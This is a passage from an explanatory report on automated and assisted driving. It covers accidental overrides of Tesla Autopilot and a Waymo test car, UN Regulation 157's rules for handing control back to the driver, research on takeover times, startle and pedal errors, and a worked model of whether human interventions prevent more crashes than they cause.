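Nearly half of respondents thought that steering a Level 2 car would also give them control of the speed. The researchers checked the manuals of nine brands and found that the car kept controlling the speed in all of them. Respondents disagreed with one another, yet fewer than 3% of answers were "I don't know". However, the survey recorded expectations rather than driving, and many respondents had never used either function.

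People split almost evenly over who would steer after they braked at Level 3. Both answers could be right under UN Regulation 157, because braking deactivates the system only if the person is holding the wheel. About a third said they wouldn't have their hands on the wheel after braking. The system would keep steering for them in a car built to that regulation, but nobody would be steering in a car whose brake pedal switches everything off.

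#### The crash record

The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, investigated Autopilot and reviewed 956 crashes in which it was initially alleged to be in use. NHTSA set aside those with too little data, those where another vehicle was at fault and those unrelated to the investigation, which left 467. Its *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) classifies 111 of these, nearly a quarter, as "inadvertent steering override", in which Autosteer switched off but cruise control stayed on.

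The investigators studied 55 of the 111 crashes in detail, using video, crash recorders and data logs. In some, the driver's steering input exceeded the override threshold and the car drifted out of its lane. In others, intermittent inputs added up to a change of direction. In 43 of the 55, the car crashed less than 5 seconds after the override.

There is little time because even a small steering error quickly takes a car to the edge of its lane. At 110 km/h, a car covers about 31 metres per second, so if it points one degree away from the lane's direction, it moves sideways at about 0.5 m/s. A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.6 m lane has 0.9 m to spare on each side, so it reaches the line in under two seconds.

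Accidental override is clearly a problem outside the laboratory too, although NHTSA wrote only that drivers in the 111 crashes "may have inadvertently or unknowingly" switched Autosteer off. It blamed both disengaged drivers and the design of the system. Some of the drivers were probably not looking at the road. None of the 111 crashes was fatal, whereas 13 of the 211 in which a Tesla ran into something in its path were. There is no count of how often drivers override Autosteer by accident and notice in time, so the figures don't give a rate.

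Tesla recalled all its cars with Autopilot in December 2023, after discussions with NHTSA, because Autopilot's controls might not be enough to keep drivers supervising. NHTSA also found that competing systems suspended lane centring while the driver steered, then resumed it without further action from the driver. That should shorten the time a driver goes without steering assistance while unaware that it is off.

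#### What Tesla's software does now

According to Tesla's Model 3 manual as of July 2026, the effect of steering manually while *Autosteer* is on depends on a setting that not every car has. If the driver has chosen to switch Autosteer on with a double click, steering manually cancels Autosteer but leaves cruise control running. If the driver has chosen a single click, steering manually cancels both.

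This removes the partial override for some drivers, but it means the same movement of the wheel can have either of two effects, a well-known cause of mode errors. Someone who borrows the car might notice that one click starts Autosteer, but they would also need to know how this affects the car's speed when they swerve.

Tesla has also changed its more capable driver assistance system, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*. The chapter on it in a late-2024 Cybertruck manual states that cruise control remains active after the driver steers. By August 2026, the Model S instructions for the system listed separate cruise control and Autosteer as unavailable whenever it was enabled, and no longer mentioned any function that kept running after a steering override. According to InsideEVs, Tesla has removed Autosteer from the cheapest versions of the Model 3 and Model Y but kept cruise control.

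Cancelling everything can also create a hazard. An owner's report in NHTSA's *2026 Tesla Model Y Complaint* (2025) describes a swerve on a busy motorway to avoid a car that was cutting in. The swerve cancelled the cruise control as well as the steering, and the car slowed abruptly in its new lane. The owner, who had driven an older Model Y for four years, had to accelerate hard to avoid being hit from behind. The report is unverified, but it fits the manual, which warns that the car slows instead of coasting when Autosteer cancels, as if the driver had lifted their foot off the accelerator.

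Cancelling the cruise control would have done little to prevent the crashes in NHTSA's files through slowing alone. If the car in the calculation above lost speed at 2 m/s², it would still be travelling at about 98 km/h when it reached the line. The main benefit is that the driver would feel the car slow down. Kim and colleagues report that in a 2020 on-road study by Wilson and colleagues, drivers often noticed from the car's speed, rather than the display, that the automation had changed. Leaving cruise control on removes this clue. A sensible compromise might be to end both functions but reduce the speed gently at first, so that the driver notices without the car becoming an obstacle.

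### A foot on the accelerator

In June 2018, a trained operator accidentally overrode the self-driving software of a Chrysler Pacifica minivan that Waymo was testing on a freeway in Mountain View, California. He was alone in the minivan and appeared to doze off after about an hour. He touched the accelerator, which switched the software off, and the minivan hit the median, according to Quartz's *Waymo’s self-driving car crashed because its human driver fell asleep*, which relied on reporting by The Information. A bell signalled the change to manual mode and another audio alert followed, but he didn't react to either, according to TaxiPoint's *Waymo's autonomous vehicle crashed after it's human backup driver fell asleep* (2018). Nobody was hurt, but the crash damaged a tyre and the bumper.

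Jalopnik's *Google's Waymo Self-Driving Car Crashed After Driver Dozed Off Back In June* bases its account on anonymous sources. People who claimed to have seen a video described the driver dozing, and others familiar with the incident described the foot on the pedal. Waymo later put two operators in the car for night-time tests.

This crash, which people often cite as an example of mode confusion, is better described as an accidental override by an inattentive person, because the man was asleep and had no belief about who was driving. If he had been awake but unaware that his foot had moved, the bell might have been enough.

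The design of the override made the operator's inattention much more dangerous. The car was steering itself adequately until he pressed a pedal that doesn't control steering, and the override turned off the automated steering too. If his hands had been off the wheel, a system built to Regulation 157 would have kept steering and started a takeover request.

### Watching drivers on a real road

Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson had 16 people drive a modified Volvo XC90 on a highway in Gothenburg in September 2022. All commuted by car and used adaptive cruise control. The car offered manual driving, Level 2 and what appeared to be Level 3, in which a driver hidden in the back seat controlled the car (a Wizard-of-Oz study). Each person drove for about 45 minutes, with several handovers in each direction between driver and car. Participants said aloud what they were thinking, and cameras recorded their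 hands and the dashboard.

| What the researchers observed | Times | Drivers, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Switched Level 2 off by accident with a pedal | 6 | 3 |
| Took their hands off the wheel in Level 2, against instructions | 11 | 5 |
| Kept their hands on the wheel in Level 3, where they didn't need to | 12 | 3 |
| Were unsure of the mode after a takeover request | 3 | 3 |

The three people who switched Level 2 off by accident eventually noticed from the display but couldn't work out why it had happened, so they did it again. One of them remarked, "Disengaged. Something again." After a takeover request from Level 3, two people expected the car to return to Level 2, which they had used before, but they were driving manually. This is the dangerous kind of mode confusion, though it arose only at the first request. Drivers also tried 19 times to switch on Level 3 where it wasn't available.

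Some of these observations are ambiguous. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that people who took their hands off the wheel in Level 2 might have misunderstood the instructions or been testing the system. In two of the 11 cases, their hands hovered next to the wheel, which suggests curiosity. Keeping your hands on the wheel in Level 3 is allowed and may be a habit.

A sample of sixteen people is too small to establish how common these errors are, and about 45 minutes with an unfamiliar car is likely to produce more of them than a year of ownership. In Wilson's study, accidental disengagements occurred early in the trials. The Gothenburg researchers also told participants, for safety, not to use the brake or the wheel during Level 3. The study is therefore good evidence that people accidentally switch off driver assistance on real roads, but it couldn't test whether they would accidentally switch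 off an ADS.

### Do the remedies work?

#### Lights and sounds

Regulation 157 requires a light that shows when the system is active. According to UNECE, the light must include a symbol, such as a steering wheel with "A" or "AUTO", and an indication easy to see in peripheral vision, for example on the rim of the wheel. This indication must change when a takeover request begins, perhaps by flashing or changing colour.

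Deactivation also requires a visual signal, but the active light going out is enough. A sound must accompany this signal unless the system already sounded an alert during a takeover request. The sound matters most in an accidental override, when there may have been no such request, because people easily miss a light going out, especially one they had stopped looking at.

A chime isn't enough by itself to ensure that drivers notice when the automation switches off. Drivers in Wilson's study failed to notice an unintended deactivation even though a sound accompanied the visual cue. Tesla's manuals describe chimes when Autosteer cancels, yet NHTSA still found 111 crashes. Chimes may still help, since crash files leave out drivers who hear the chime and take the wheel. Part of the problem may be that modern cars chime for many reasons, from seat belts to speed limits.

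Sarter and Woods suggested signals that people can feel as well as hear. These seem promising for cars, since drivers already notice changes in speed. A signal doesn't delay the input of a person who needs control at once, although a loud alarm may startle them.

#### Making people press twice

The Gothenburg car had a safeguard like the double or long press that Regulation 157 suggests for the off switch. Drivers had to press and hold two buttons at once to end Level 3, but could end Level 2 with a single press, the brake or a sustained push on the accelerator. The researchers reported six accidental deactivations, all of Level 2 and all involving a pedal. This is consistent with the two-button press preventing accidental deactivation of Level 3, but doesn't prove it, because the researchers had also forbidden drivers to use the brake or wheel during Level 3.

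At 130 km/h, a car travels 36 metres during a one-second press. That is acceptable for a switch, because someone in a hurry can turn the wheel instead. Requiring drivers to confirm steering or braking with a second action would be a bad idea, because an emergency swerve may be over before they could confirm it. Two-step deactivation therefore protects only the switch, which is the control people are least likely to use in an emergency. In the survey by Kim and colleagues, only 34% of people said they would respond to a takeover request by pressing a button, whereas 73% would put their hands on the wheel and 55% would brake.

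#### Checking for hands

Requiring a hand on the wheel before a pedal can deactivate the system addresses the kind of accident that Waymo had. The drawback is small, because someone who brakes without holding the wheel still slows the car at once and only has to take hold of the wheel to gain full control.

It does much less for accidental steering, since a hand on the wheel usually causes the problem. In Tesla's system, the check for hands can itself lead to an accidental override. The system detects hands partly by torque, so Tesla tells drivers to turn the wheel very lightly, without enough force to take over the steering. A driver who responds to the reminder a little too firmly will switch off the automated steering. A touch-sensitive rim avoids this because it can detect a hand that isn't applying force.

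A more ambitious approach is to block an input until the system has established what the person wants. Sarter and Woods pointed out that such "forcing functions" need either a single correct action for each intention or a machine that can infer the intention. Otherwise the machine has to query almost everything, often at the worst time. In a car, a driver swerving to avoid a child would have to confirm that they meant to steer.

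#### Having fewer modes

Sarter and Woods' first recommendation was to reduce the number and complexity of modes. There is some direct evidence for this in cars. Feldhütter and colleagues found in 2018 that people made more mode errors when a car alternated between Level 2 and Level 3 than when it offered only one. Training also helps. Kim and colleagues cite several studies in which trained drivers made fewer mode-related errors, though the pilots in the simulator show that people can know the rules and still not apply them in time.

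With fewer modes, a driver who swerves takes over everything, including the speed. That is easier to understand but more work at a difficult moment, as the Model Y owner found. Regulation 157 makes this trade-off by not letting a lane keeping system switch to ordinary cruise control when it deactivates.

A robotaxi with no manual mode for riders goes furthest in preventing mode confusion. Riders who know they can never take over can't mistakenly believe that they have, but they also can't take over when they need to. Police officers and Waymo's own drivers use both modes in the same car, so they can still mistake one for the other.

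## Startle, surprise and late takeovers

People can take over badly even when they know whether they or the system is driving. They may flinch, misunderstand what has happened, or start steering before they notice a motorcycle in the next lane.

### Flinching, puzzling and catching up

Startle is an involuntary reflex. Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) write in *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* that within 100 milliseconds of an abrupt, intense stimulus, the eyes typically blink, the shoulders rise, the elbows bend and the fingers curl. If the threat continues, the heart speeds up and attention may narrow. If the person has one hand on the steering wheel, the bending elbow could turn it before they decide to do anything.

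Surprise is a mismatch between what happens and what a person expected. A car that moves quietly onto the hard shoulder surprises a person without startling them. The person stops what they are doing and looks for an explanation. *Beyond Overt Reactions* (2026), a study of people's responses to odd behaviour by in-vehicle systems, distinguishes brief surprise, when the reason soon becomes clear, from confusion, when it doesn't. Surprise can delay an input or lead to the wrong one. For example, someone may think the car has failed and steer back into the lane when it was making room for an ambulance.

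Situation awareness takes longest to recover. *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* (Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, 2026) cites on-road research in which drivers took at least 15 seconds after a takeover to look at the road ahead as much as they normally would. A car at 100 km/h travels 417 metres in 15 seconds. A driver who has not yet regained situation awareness may steer smoothly into an occupied lane.

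Chen and colleagues tested how startle and surprise affect thinking. They had 26 professional pilots fly a simulated light aircraft through eight scenarios, including a lightning strike, a failed display and cargo that broke loose with a loud scraping noise. The pilots also heard a series of numbers and had to click a button once for odd numbers and twice for even ones. They tended to answer more slowly when they were more startled, but surprise had no significant effect. This doesn't show that surprise is harmless, because the pilots rated their own reactions and the researchers had explained startle and surprise to them first, which must have made them harder to surprise.

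Startle may also lead to the wrong action. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* gives the example of Colgan Air Flight 3407. When the aircraft stalled, the pilot instinctively pulled back on the controls, which makes a stall worse.

However, a startling noise can speed up the right action. Griffith, Akkem and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of a startle-based warning, age, sex, and secondary task*, seated 28 people in a driver's compartment on a sled that jerked sideways like a swerving car. As soon as it moved, they had to turn a steering wheel to line up two markers. A 105-decibel beep a quarter of a second before the jerk reduced the time adults took to touch the wheel from 470 to 435 milliseconds. A car at 100 km/h travels about a metre in the time saved. The beep didn't help teenagers in the same way. In the group's earlier work, it also made adults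 steer more accurately. But the participants already knew which movement to make. A loud noise may release a prepared movement sooner, but it is little help to someone who still has to choose between braking and steering.

### How long a takeover takes

Researchers define the end of a takeover differently. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found that some researchers count a takeover as complete when the person's hands are back on the wheel. Others use the first conscious input, usually defined as turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or moving the brake pedal more than 10% of its travel. A person can do either of these before reaching the last stage, stabilisation, when they are driving steadily. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* argues that researchers have often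 overlooked this stage.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), the largest synthesis, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants and measured takeover time to the driver's first input. The average was 2.72 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels 76 metres. The 520 means for different groups and conditions, some estimated from medians, ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. Individual drivers varied more than this, because each mean averages over several drivers. Conditions with longer average times also tended to have a wider spread of times.

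*Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), which trained a prediction model on the same data, excluded the 19.79-second mean as an outlier because no other mean exceeded 8.7 seconds. That figure apparently comes from an experiment in which people had a 60-second countdown, so they had no reason to hurry.

More generally, people take over more slowly when they have more time. In experiments that compared time budgets, takeovers took an average of 1.35 seconds longer with a long budget than with a short one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people use the extra time to check their mirrors or adjust their seating position, so a slow takeover may be a careful one.

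Their statistical model shows how the influences combine. It works with the logarithm of takeover time, so each influence multiplies the time instead of adding a fixed number of seconds:

takeover time ≈ 2.15 s × e^(sum of the coefficients for whatever differs from the baseline)

The baseline is an urgent takeover at Level 3 or above, with an audible request, by someone who is doing a visual task without holding a device and doesn't have to deal with other traffic. It takes 2.15 seconds on average. Holding a device has a coefficient of 0.231, which makes the takeover 26% longer (e^0.231 = 1.26). Having to take other road users into account makes it 20% longer. Someone holding a phone in traffic would take 2.15 × 1.26 × 1.20 = 3.25 seconds on average, and the car would travel 90 metres instead of 60.

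Planned handovers can take much longer. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, asked 26 people in a simulator to resume driving when there was no emergency. Their times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, according to Eureka's *takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. At 100 km/h, a car travels 53 to 714 metres in that time. People who had been reading a newspaper were slower and more variable than those who had been monitoring the system. The researchers wanted designers to consider the whole range as well as the average, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). That seems right, since the slowest people are in the most danger.

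Simulators may exaggerate the delay. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car, and Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite research in which people responded faster on the road. Liang and colleagues calculate an average delay of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, but the people taking over were probably trained test drivers who were already watching the road. On the other hand, the averages leave out people who never responded, which makes the delay look shorter than it is.

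### Phones, sleep, alcohol and age

Holding a device delays a takeover more than looking at one does. In direct comparisons, a handheld device added 1.33 seconds to the takeover time, or 37 metres at 100 km/h, whereas a hands-free visual task added only 0.29 seconds. Drivers need time to put the device down and move their arms back to the wheel. Zhang and colleagues recommend that carmakers not allow handheld activities if a takeover could be urgent, and suggest a mounted display instead.

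Drivers whose eyes were closed before a takeover took 1.19 seconds longer to take control. This estimate comes from five or fewer studies, and a volunteer with closed eyes may be much easier to rouse than someone who has been asleep for half an hour. Zhang and colleagues warn that their averages can't predict crashes, which may depend on extreme cases such as a sleeping driver.

Under UN Regulation 157's availability check, the system may take up to 30 seconds to classify a sleeping person as unavailable. It must then warn them immediately, and issue a takeover request if they haven't responded after 15 seconds. It normally can't begin its stopping manoeuvre until 10 seconds after the request. A sleeping person could therefore travel for 55 seconds, or about 1.5 km at 100 km/h, before the car began to stop, though the system would be driving throughout.

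Zhang and colleagues note that their analysis didn't cover the effects of alcohol or fatigue. Their averages presumably come mostly from people who were sober and rested, so they are a poor guide to how a robotaxi rider would respond on the way home from a bar.

Age had no consistent effect on takeover time, even though some experiments compared people of about 20 with people of about 70. Older people may compensate by taking over promptly or by being less absorbed in other activities. However, they press the wrong pedal more often, which is a particularly dangerous error.

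### What ten seconds allows

Under Regulation 157, a takeover request must become more insistent within 4 seconds and include a warning the person can feel, such as a vibration, unless the car is stationary. The car's own screens must stop showing films or anything else unrelated to driving as soon as the request begins. The table compares the 10 seconds that must normally pass before the stopping manoeuvre with the times people took in the studies.

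| Event | Time | Distance at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Adults touch the wheel after a startling beep and a jerk (Griffith and colleagues) | 0.435 s | 12 m |
| Average takeover (Zhang and colleagues) | 2.72 s | 76 m |
| Latest point at which the request must escalate (UNECE) | 4 s | 111 m |
| Slowest group average apart from the outlier | 8.7 s | 242 m |
| Earliest normal start of the stopping manoeuvre (UNECE) | 10 s | 278 m |
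| Attention to the road ahead returns to normal | at least 15 s | at least 417 m |
| Slowest person in the planned handovers (Eriksson and Stanton) | 25.7 s | 714 m |

Ten seconds is enough for most people to begin driving. Liang and colleagues divide the available time into the takeover and a buffer for steadying the car and dealing with whatever prompted the request. The studies in their review recommend between 5 and 15 seconds in total, with an average buffer of 6 seconds. In one study, keeping collisions below the target required a buffer of at least 4 seconds; by that standard, 10 seconds is enough for anyone who takes over within 6 seconds.

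People who are slow to take over have some protection because the system keeps driving. When it brakes to a stop, it should normally decelerate at no more than 4 m/s². At that rate, a car travelling at 100 km/h stops in about 7 seconds and 97 metres. If braking starts 10 seconds after the request, the car could be stationary at 17 seconds. By the time the slowest person in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment took over, it would have been stopped for almost 9 seconds.

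A hazard may arrive before the 10 seconds are up. For a planned event, such as the motorway exit, the system must request a takeover early enough to stop the car before reaching it. For an unplanned one, such as a load falling from a lorry, it doesn't have to make the request until it detects the problem, and it may have to brake or swerve by itself. After a severe failure, it may start the stopping manoeuvre immediately.

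A fast response can also leave a person with less protection than a slow one. After a request, a driver can switch the system off just by taking hold of the wheel while looking at the road. Someone could do this in 3 seconds but need another 12 before they are watching the road normally. Regulation 157 is therefore better at ensuring that somebody or something is driving than that the new driver understands the traffic.

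Liang and colleagues conclude that takeover results improve as people get more time, then worsen when the time is unnecessarily long, partly because people may treat a very early request as a false alarm. In one experiment they cite, 7 seconds was too long at 80 km/h but suitable at 100 to 130 km/h. They favour adapting the time to the person and the situation, but before each request the car would have to predict how long the person will need to take over.

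### Quick hands and bad driving

Drivers can take over quickly but badly. Zhang and colleagues cite several studies in which people responded fast but braked or steered too hard, especially when they had little time or a demanding mental task.

Steering too far is much more dangerous at high speed. Suppose a car has 2.8 metres between its axles, and its front wheels turn one degree for every 15 degrees of the steering wheel. Jerking the steering wheel 10 degrees, about 3 centimetres at the rim, puts the car on a curve with a radius of roughly 240 metres. Ignoring tyre slip, the sideways acceleration (speed squared divided by radius) is 0.3 m/s² at 30 km/h and 3.2 m/s² at 100 km/h. If the person holds the wheel there for one second at 100 km/h, the car moves about 1.6 metres sideways, enough to leave its lane.

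People may also start by steering the wrong way. In *Interaction of oculomotor and manual behavior*, participants in a driving simulation had to steer towards or away from something. They first turned the wrong way in 5% of trials or fewer when the instruction stayed the same, but in about 45% when it varied. They usually corrected themselves after about 0.23 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels about 6 metres. Switching between arbitrary instructions is harder than avoiding an obvious obstacle, so the 45% figure won't carry over to real roads. But the experiment does show that having to choose a direction under time pressure can make people turn the wrong way much more often.

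*Expert-based controllability assessment of control transitions from automated to manual driving* sets out a method for rating takeovers. The method counts braking as deficient if it is too weak, too strong, too late or missing. Braking too hard might look cautious in a simulator with an empty road behind, but on a busy motorway the driver behind also has to react.

In the experiment described in *Highly automated driving*, working memory was the best predictor of a successful takeover, followed by hand–eye coordination and driving experience. However, people who were better at inhibiting their responses were more likely to crash. Perhaps they held back when they needed to act, but this is a guess.

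### The wrong pedal

The *Pedal Misapplication Study* by TRL, a British transport research organisation, defines pedal misapplication as pressing the accelerator instead of the brake, or the brake instead of the accelerator. The first mistake is usually worse because the car speeds up when the person expects it to slow down, and someone who still believes they are braking will probably press harder.

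Startle seems to make the consequences of pressing the wrong pedal worse. In a simulator study by Hosokawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022), startled drivers pressed the pedal faster. The study also found that pivoting the foot at the ankle, which takes less movement than lifting the whole leg, makes it easier to hit the accelerator when trying to brake.

A fallback user whose feet have been away from the pedals for forty minutes may be more likely to press the wrong one. Hasegawa, Kimura and Takeda (2020) found in *Pedal Misapplication* that people made this error more often after a longer interruption, according to the summary in *Electric Bus Pedal Misapplication Detection Based on Phase Space Reconstruction Method*. Participants were interrupted by another task during a laboratory pedal task, so the result only suggests what might happen after a long period of automated driving.

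People can be slow to notice the mistake. *Age-related differences in correction behavior for unintended acceleration* reports that drivers who caused serious accidents kept pressing the accelerator for 1 to 12 seconds. A car that accelerates from rest at 3 m/s² for 4 seconds travels 24 metres and reaches 43 km/h.

This error is rare among most drivers. In Japan in 2018, it accounted for 0.6% of fatal collisions involving drivers under 75, but 7.8% of those involving drivers over 75, according to *Kinematic and Electrophysiological Characteristics of Pedal Operation by Elderly Drivers*. Slower movement may not explain the difference. In a simulator experiment described in *Lower extremities task of pressing an “accelerator” or a “brake”*, older people were worse at correcting unintended acceleration but not significantly slower at ordinary pedal presses. A simple reaction test would therefore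 not detect the problem.

In *Pedal Misapplication*, a thesis on real crashes, Smith concludes that a system could provide a substantially higher safety benefit if it detected a pedal error, suppressed the acceleration and applied the brakes. However, the system described in *Research on Pedal Operation Characteristics for Detecting Pedal Misapplication* (2025) works only from standstill to creeping speed, so it would not help in a takeover on a motorway.

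### What makes takeovers better

People take over much faster with practice. In one experiment, they were about one second faster the second time, which saves 28 metres at 100 km/h. Bazilinskyy and colleagues also cite on-road studies in which people became faster over several rides. This is encouraging for owners who take over every day, but most of the experiments tested the same people repeatedly, so many published averages understate how long a person's first takeover takes.

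Drivers also took over 1.41 seconds faster when the request was audible or vibrating than when it was purely visual, though this figure comes from only a few studies. Drivers who could anticipate the request took over about half a second faster.

Regulation 157 allows steering support to fade out gradually, which should help with oversteering because it could soften a sudden jerk of the wheel. It can't help a driver who steers smoothly in the wrong direction.

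In some experiments, people take over very well. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* tested drivers in a simulator whose automation failed without warning. They left the road in nine trials (0.25%). A demanding mental task slowed them and reduced their safety margin, but they nearly always kept the car in its lane. However, these drivers were supervising the automation, so they didn't first have to look back at the road from something else, such as a film.

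Experts may keep supervising even when they don't have to. Bazilinskyy and colleagues put eight professional driving assessors in the back of a car in real Dutch traffic jams, with a dummy steering wheel and a screen showing the road ahead. A hidden human driver simulated a Level 3 system. The assessors could look away from the road but generally stayed attentive, and they spoke of the need to intervene early to keep traffic flowing. The study shows how experts think about taking over, but the rides were short and the dummy wheel didn't steer the car, so it doesn't show how well they would drive afterwards. Evidence from ordinary owners may be slow to arrive, because some carmakers have paused their Level 3 systems, citing weak demand, high costs and the narrow conditions in which the systems work.

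### When nobody asked the person to drive

Zhang and colleagues included only takeovers that followed a request or a critical event, and excluded those that a person starts by choice. A passenger who grabs the wheel in fright also differs from most of their participants because the passenger may have no licence, hasn't practised and didn't expect to drive.

Some of the evidence on drivers also applies to passengers, who have the same reflexes and also need time to look around before they know what is in the next lane. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites reviews which conclude that people respond to takeovers much as they do to emergencies in manual driving. It is therefore reasonable to expect that a frightened passenger would also steer harshly and make pedal errors, perhaps more often than a driver.

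The takeover times themselves don't apply here, because there is no takeover request to measure from and the danger is often that the person acts too early. Griffith's adult volunteers touched the wheel in less than half a second, far too little time to check the mirrors. They were waiting for a signal, so an unprepared passenger would probably be slower, but could still reach the wheel long before understanding the situation.

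The two situations also differ in what the car would do if nobody intervened. After a request, the system may be about to reach its limits, and it will stop the car if nobody takes over. When a passenger grabs the wheel, the system is usually still driving normally and may already be braking for whatever frightened them, so even a fairly good human response could make things worse. Reaction-time experiments can't show how often this happens, but records of crashes after test drivers intervened may offer some evidence.

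But a person who takes over unprompted isn't always panicking. A supervising driver who has watched a van drift towards the lane for several seconds may be much better informed than a fallback user who has just put down a newspaper. The important difference is whether the person was watching, and the designer can't assume that a passenger was.

The remedies are also harder to apply to passengers. A carmaker can train owners and warn them before a handover, but nothing warns a passenger that they are about to be frightened. In an ordinary car, someone in the front passenger seat can also reach the steering wheel, and so send the car into another lane, but can't reach the brake pedal.

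## Does human intervention prevent more crashes than it causes?

A person who takes control of an automated car may prevent a crash, cause one or make no difference, and it is rarely possible to tell which from the outcome alone. A test driver who brakes and avoids a crash might have acted only half a second before the system would have braked anyway, and one who crashes might still have prevented a worse crash. Judging an intervention therefore requires comparing its outcome with an estimate of what would have happened if the system had kept control.

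### The break-even condition

Interventions prevent crashes when people catch dangerous errors by the system. They cause crashes when people intervene needlessly and do it badly. The two effects cancel out when

e · h · c = f · k

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| e | Dangerous system errors per km | 1/10,000 |
| h | Share of these errors that the person catches | 0.5 |
| c | Chance that a caught error would have become a crash | 0.2 |
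| f | Needless interventions per km | 1/1,000 |
| k | Chance that a needless intervention causes a crash | 0.01 |

The left side is the number of crashes prevented per kilometre and the right side is the number caused. With these values both sides equal 1/100,000, so the person prevents one crash and causes one every 100,000 km. An intervention counts as needless if the system would have coped, even if the person had good reason to be alarmed.

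Suppose engineers then improve the system so that it makes a tenth as many dangerous errors, while the person behaves exactly as before.

| Crashes per million km | System alone | Prevented by the person | Caused by the person | Total with the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 20 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| A tenth as many errors | 2 | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| The same, but the person catches only a quarter of errors | 2 | 0.5 | 10 | 11.5 |
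| A tenth as many errors and a tenth as many needless interventions | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The person drives no worse than before, but now makes the car more than five times as likely to crash. The last row shows the hopeful case, in which people are alarmed less often as the car gets better. This probably happens to some extent, because the car makes fewer mistakes. But people are also alarmed by things that aren't mistakes, such as the car braking later than they would, and a safer system may still do these things.

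The condition is easier to apply when written as f/(e · h) = c/k. The left side is the number of needless interventions for each error caught, and the right side is 0.2/0.01, or 20. A person who intervenes needlessly fewer than 20 times for each error they catch prevents more crashes than they cause.

The formula gives every crash the same weight, regardless of severity. If the crashes that people prevent are on average ten times as harmful as those they cause, the second row of the table breaks even again. A supervisor who causes ten crashes that only dent bumpers and prevents one that would have killed a pedestrian has done well, though the formula counts this as a net increase of nine crashes.

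### Reconstructing what the car would have done

Developers estimate the missing outcome by counterfactual simulation, a computer reconstruction of what would have happened if the person hadn't intervened. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, explain how Waymo does it:

1. Engineers take the car's position, direction, speed and acceleration just before the person took over, along with the sensor recordings.
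2. They let the software that the car was running that day drive a simulated car for the next few seconds.
3. They check whether the simulated car ever overlaps with the recorded position of another road user.
4. If it does, they replace that road user's recorded path with one from a model of how people brake and swerve to avoid collisions.
5. If the two still touch, they count a simulated contact and estimate its severity, mainly from the speed and angle of impact.

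The fourth step is necessary because other people react to what the car does. Schwall and colleagues give the example of a car that slows for a pedestrian who turns out not to be crossing. The test driver takes over and resumes the original speed, so the driver behind has no reason to brake. If the simulated car slows while the recorded car behind it doesn't, the simulation shows a collision that a real driver would probably have avoided.

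The result can depend heavily on how the simulation models the other driver. Suppose two cars are travelling at 50 km/h, 12 metres apart, and the simulated car in front brakes to a stop at 5 m/s². The driver behind can brake at 6 m/s². If they react after 1 second, they stop with 1.3 metres to spare, but if they react after 1.2 seconds, they hit the car in front. Real drivers' reaction times differ by much more than 0.2 seconds. Waymo's published results use a single response for each situation, so they classify each intervention as either preventing a contact or not, without estimating the probability that it did.

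The simulations can overcount or undercount collisions. They include some that the other driver would have avoided by reacting better than the modeled driver, and they miss others that would have happened because the real driver was looking at a phone.

Outsiders can't easily check whether an intervention was necessary. To simulate what would have happened without it, they would need the sensor recordings, the exact version of the driving software and the model of other road users, which in Waymo's case is proprietary. The company that made the car therefore usually makes the judgment, and it has an interest in the answer. Simulation also has limits. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), neither simulation nor driving is enough by itself to decide whether a system is ready.

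### What Waymo's operators prevented in 2019

Waymo's cars drove 6.1 million miles (9.8 million km) around Phoenix in 2019 with a trained operator behind the wheel. In simulation, 27 of the operators' takeovers prevented a contact. In two more cases, contact happened anyway but would have been moderately worse without the takeover. The operators prevented roughly one contact per 360,000 km, which gives an empirical estimate of e · h · c, the left side of the break-even condition.

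Waymo expected no injury in 16 of the 29 simulated contacts, while five were serious enough to set off an airbag. In the worst, another vehicle turned left across the Waymo's path at a junction, and the simulated car slowed by only 12 mph before the impact. In four others, an impatient driver tried to pass on the right while the Waymo was slowing to turn right. The operator took over each time, but in the simulation the car continued its turn.

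More than 99.9% of disengagements led to no simulated contact. Since 29 did lead to contact, there must have been more than 29,000 disengagements, or at least one every 340 km. Waymo counts every switch out of automated mode, and only a tiny fraction had anything to do with safety, so this frequency doesn't show that the operators were too quick to take over. For the same reason, disengagements per kilometre are a poor measure of how dangerous a system is or how useful its supervisor is.

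Schwall and colleagues don't separately count the contacts that takeovers caused. They list 17 other contacts with an operator on board, and in 13 of these another vehicle ran into the back of the Waymo. Even if takeovers had caused all 17, operators would still have prevented more contacts than they caused. That would answer the question for Waymo in 2019 if the list included every crash in the seconds after a takeover. But with at least two exceptions, the list covers cars that were driving themselves, so it may leave out crashes in which the operator had already taken over and the system would have done better.

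These figures also describe the software of 2019, on roads with speed limits of up to 45 mph. Both the errors and the operators' opportunities to catch them must have changed since then.

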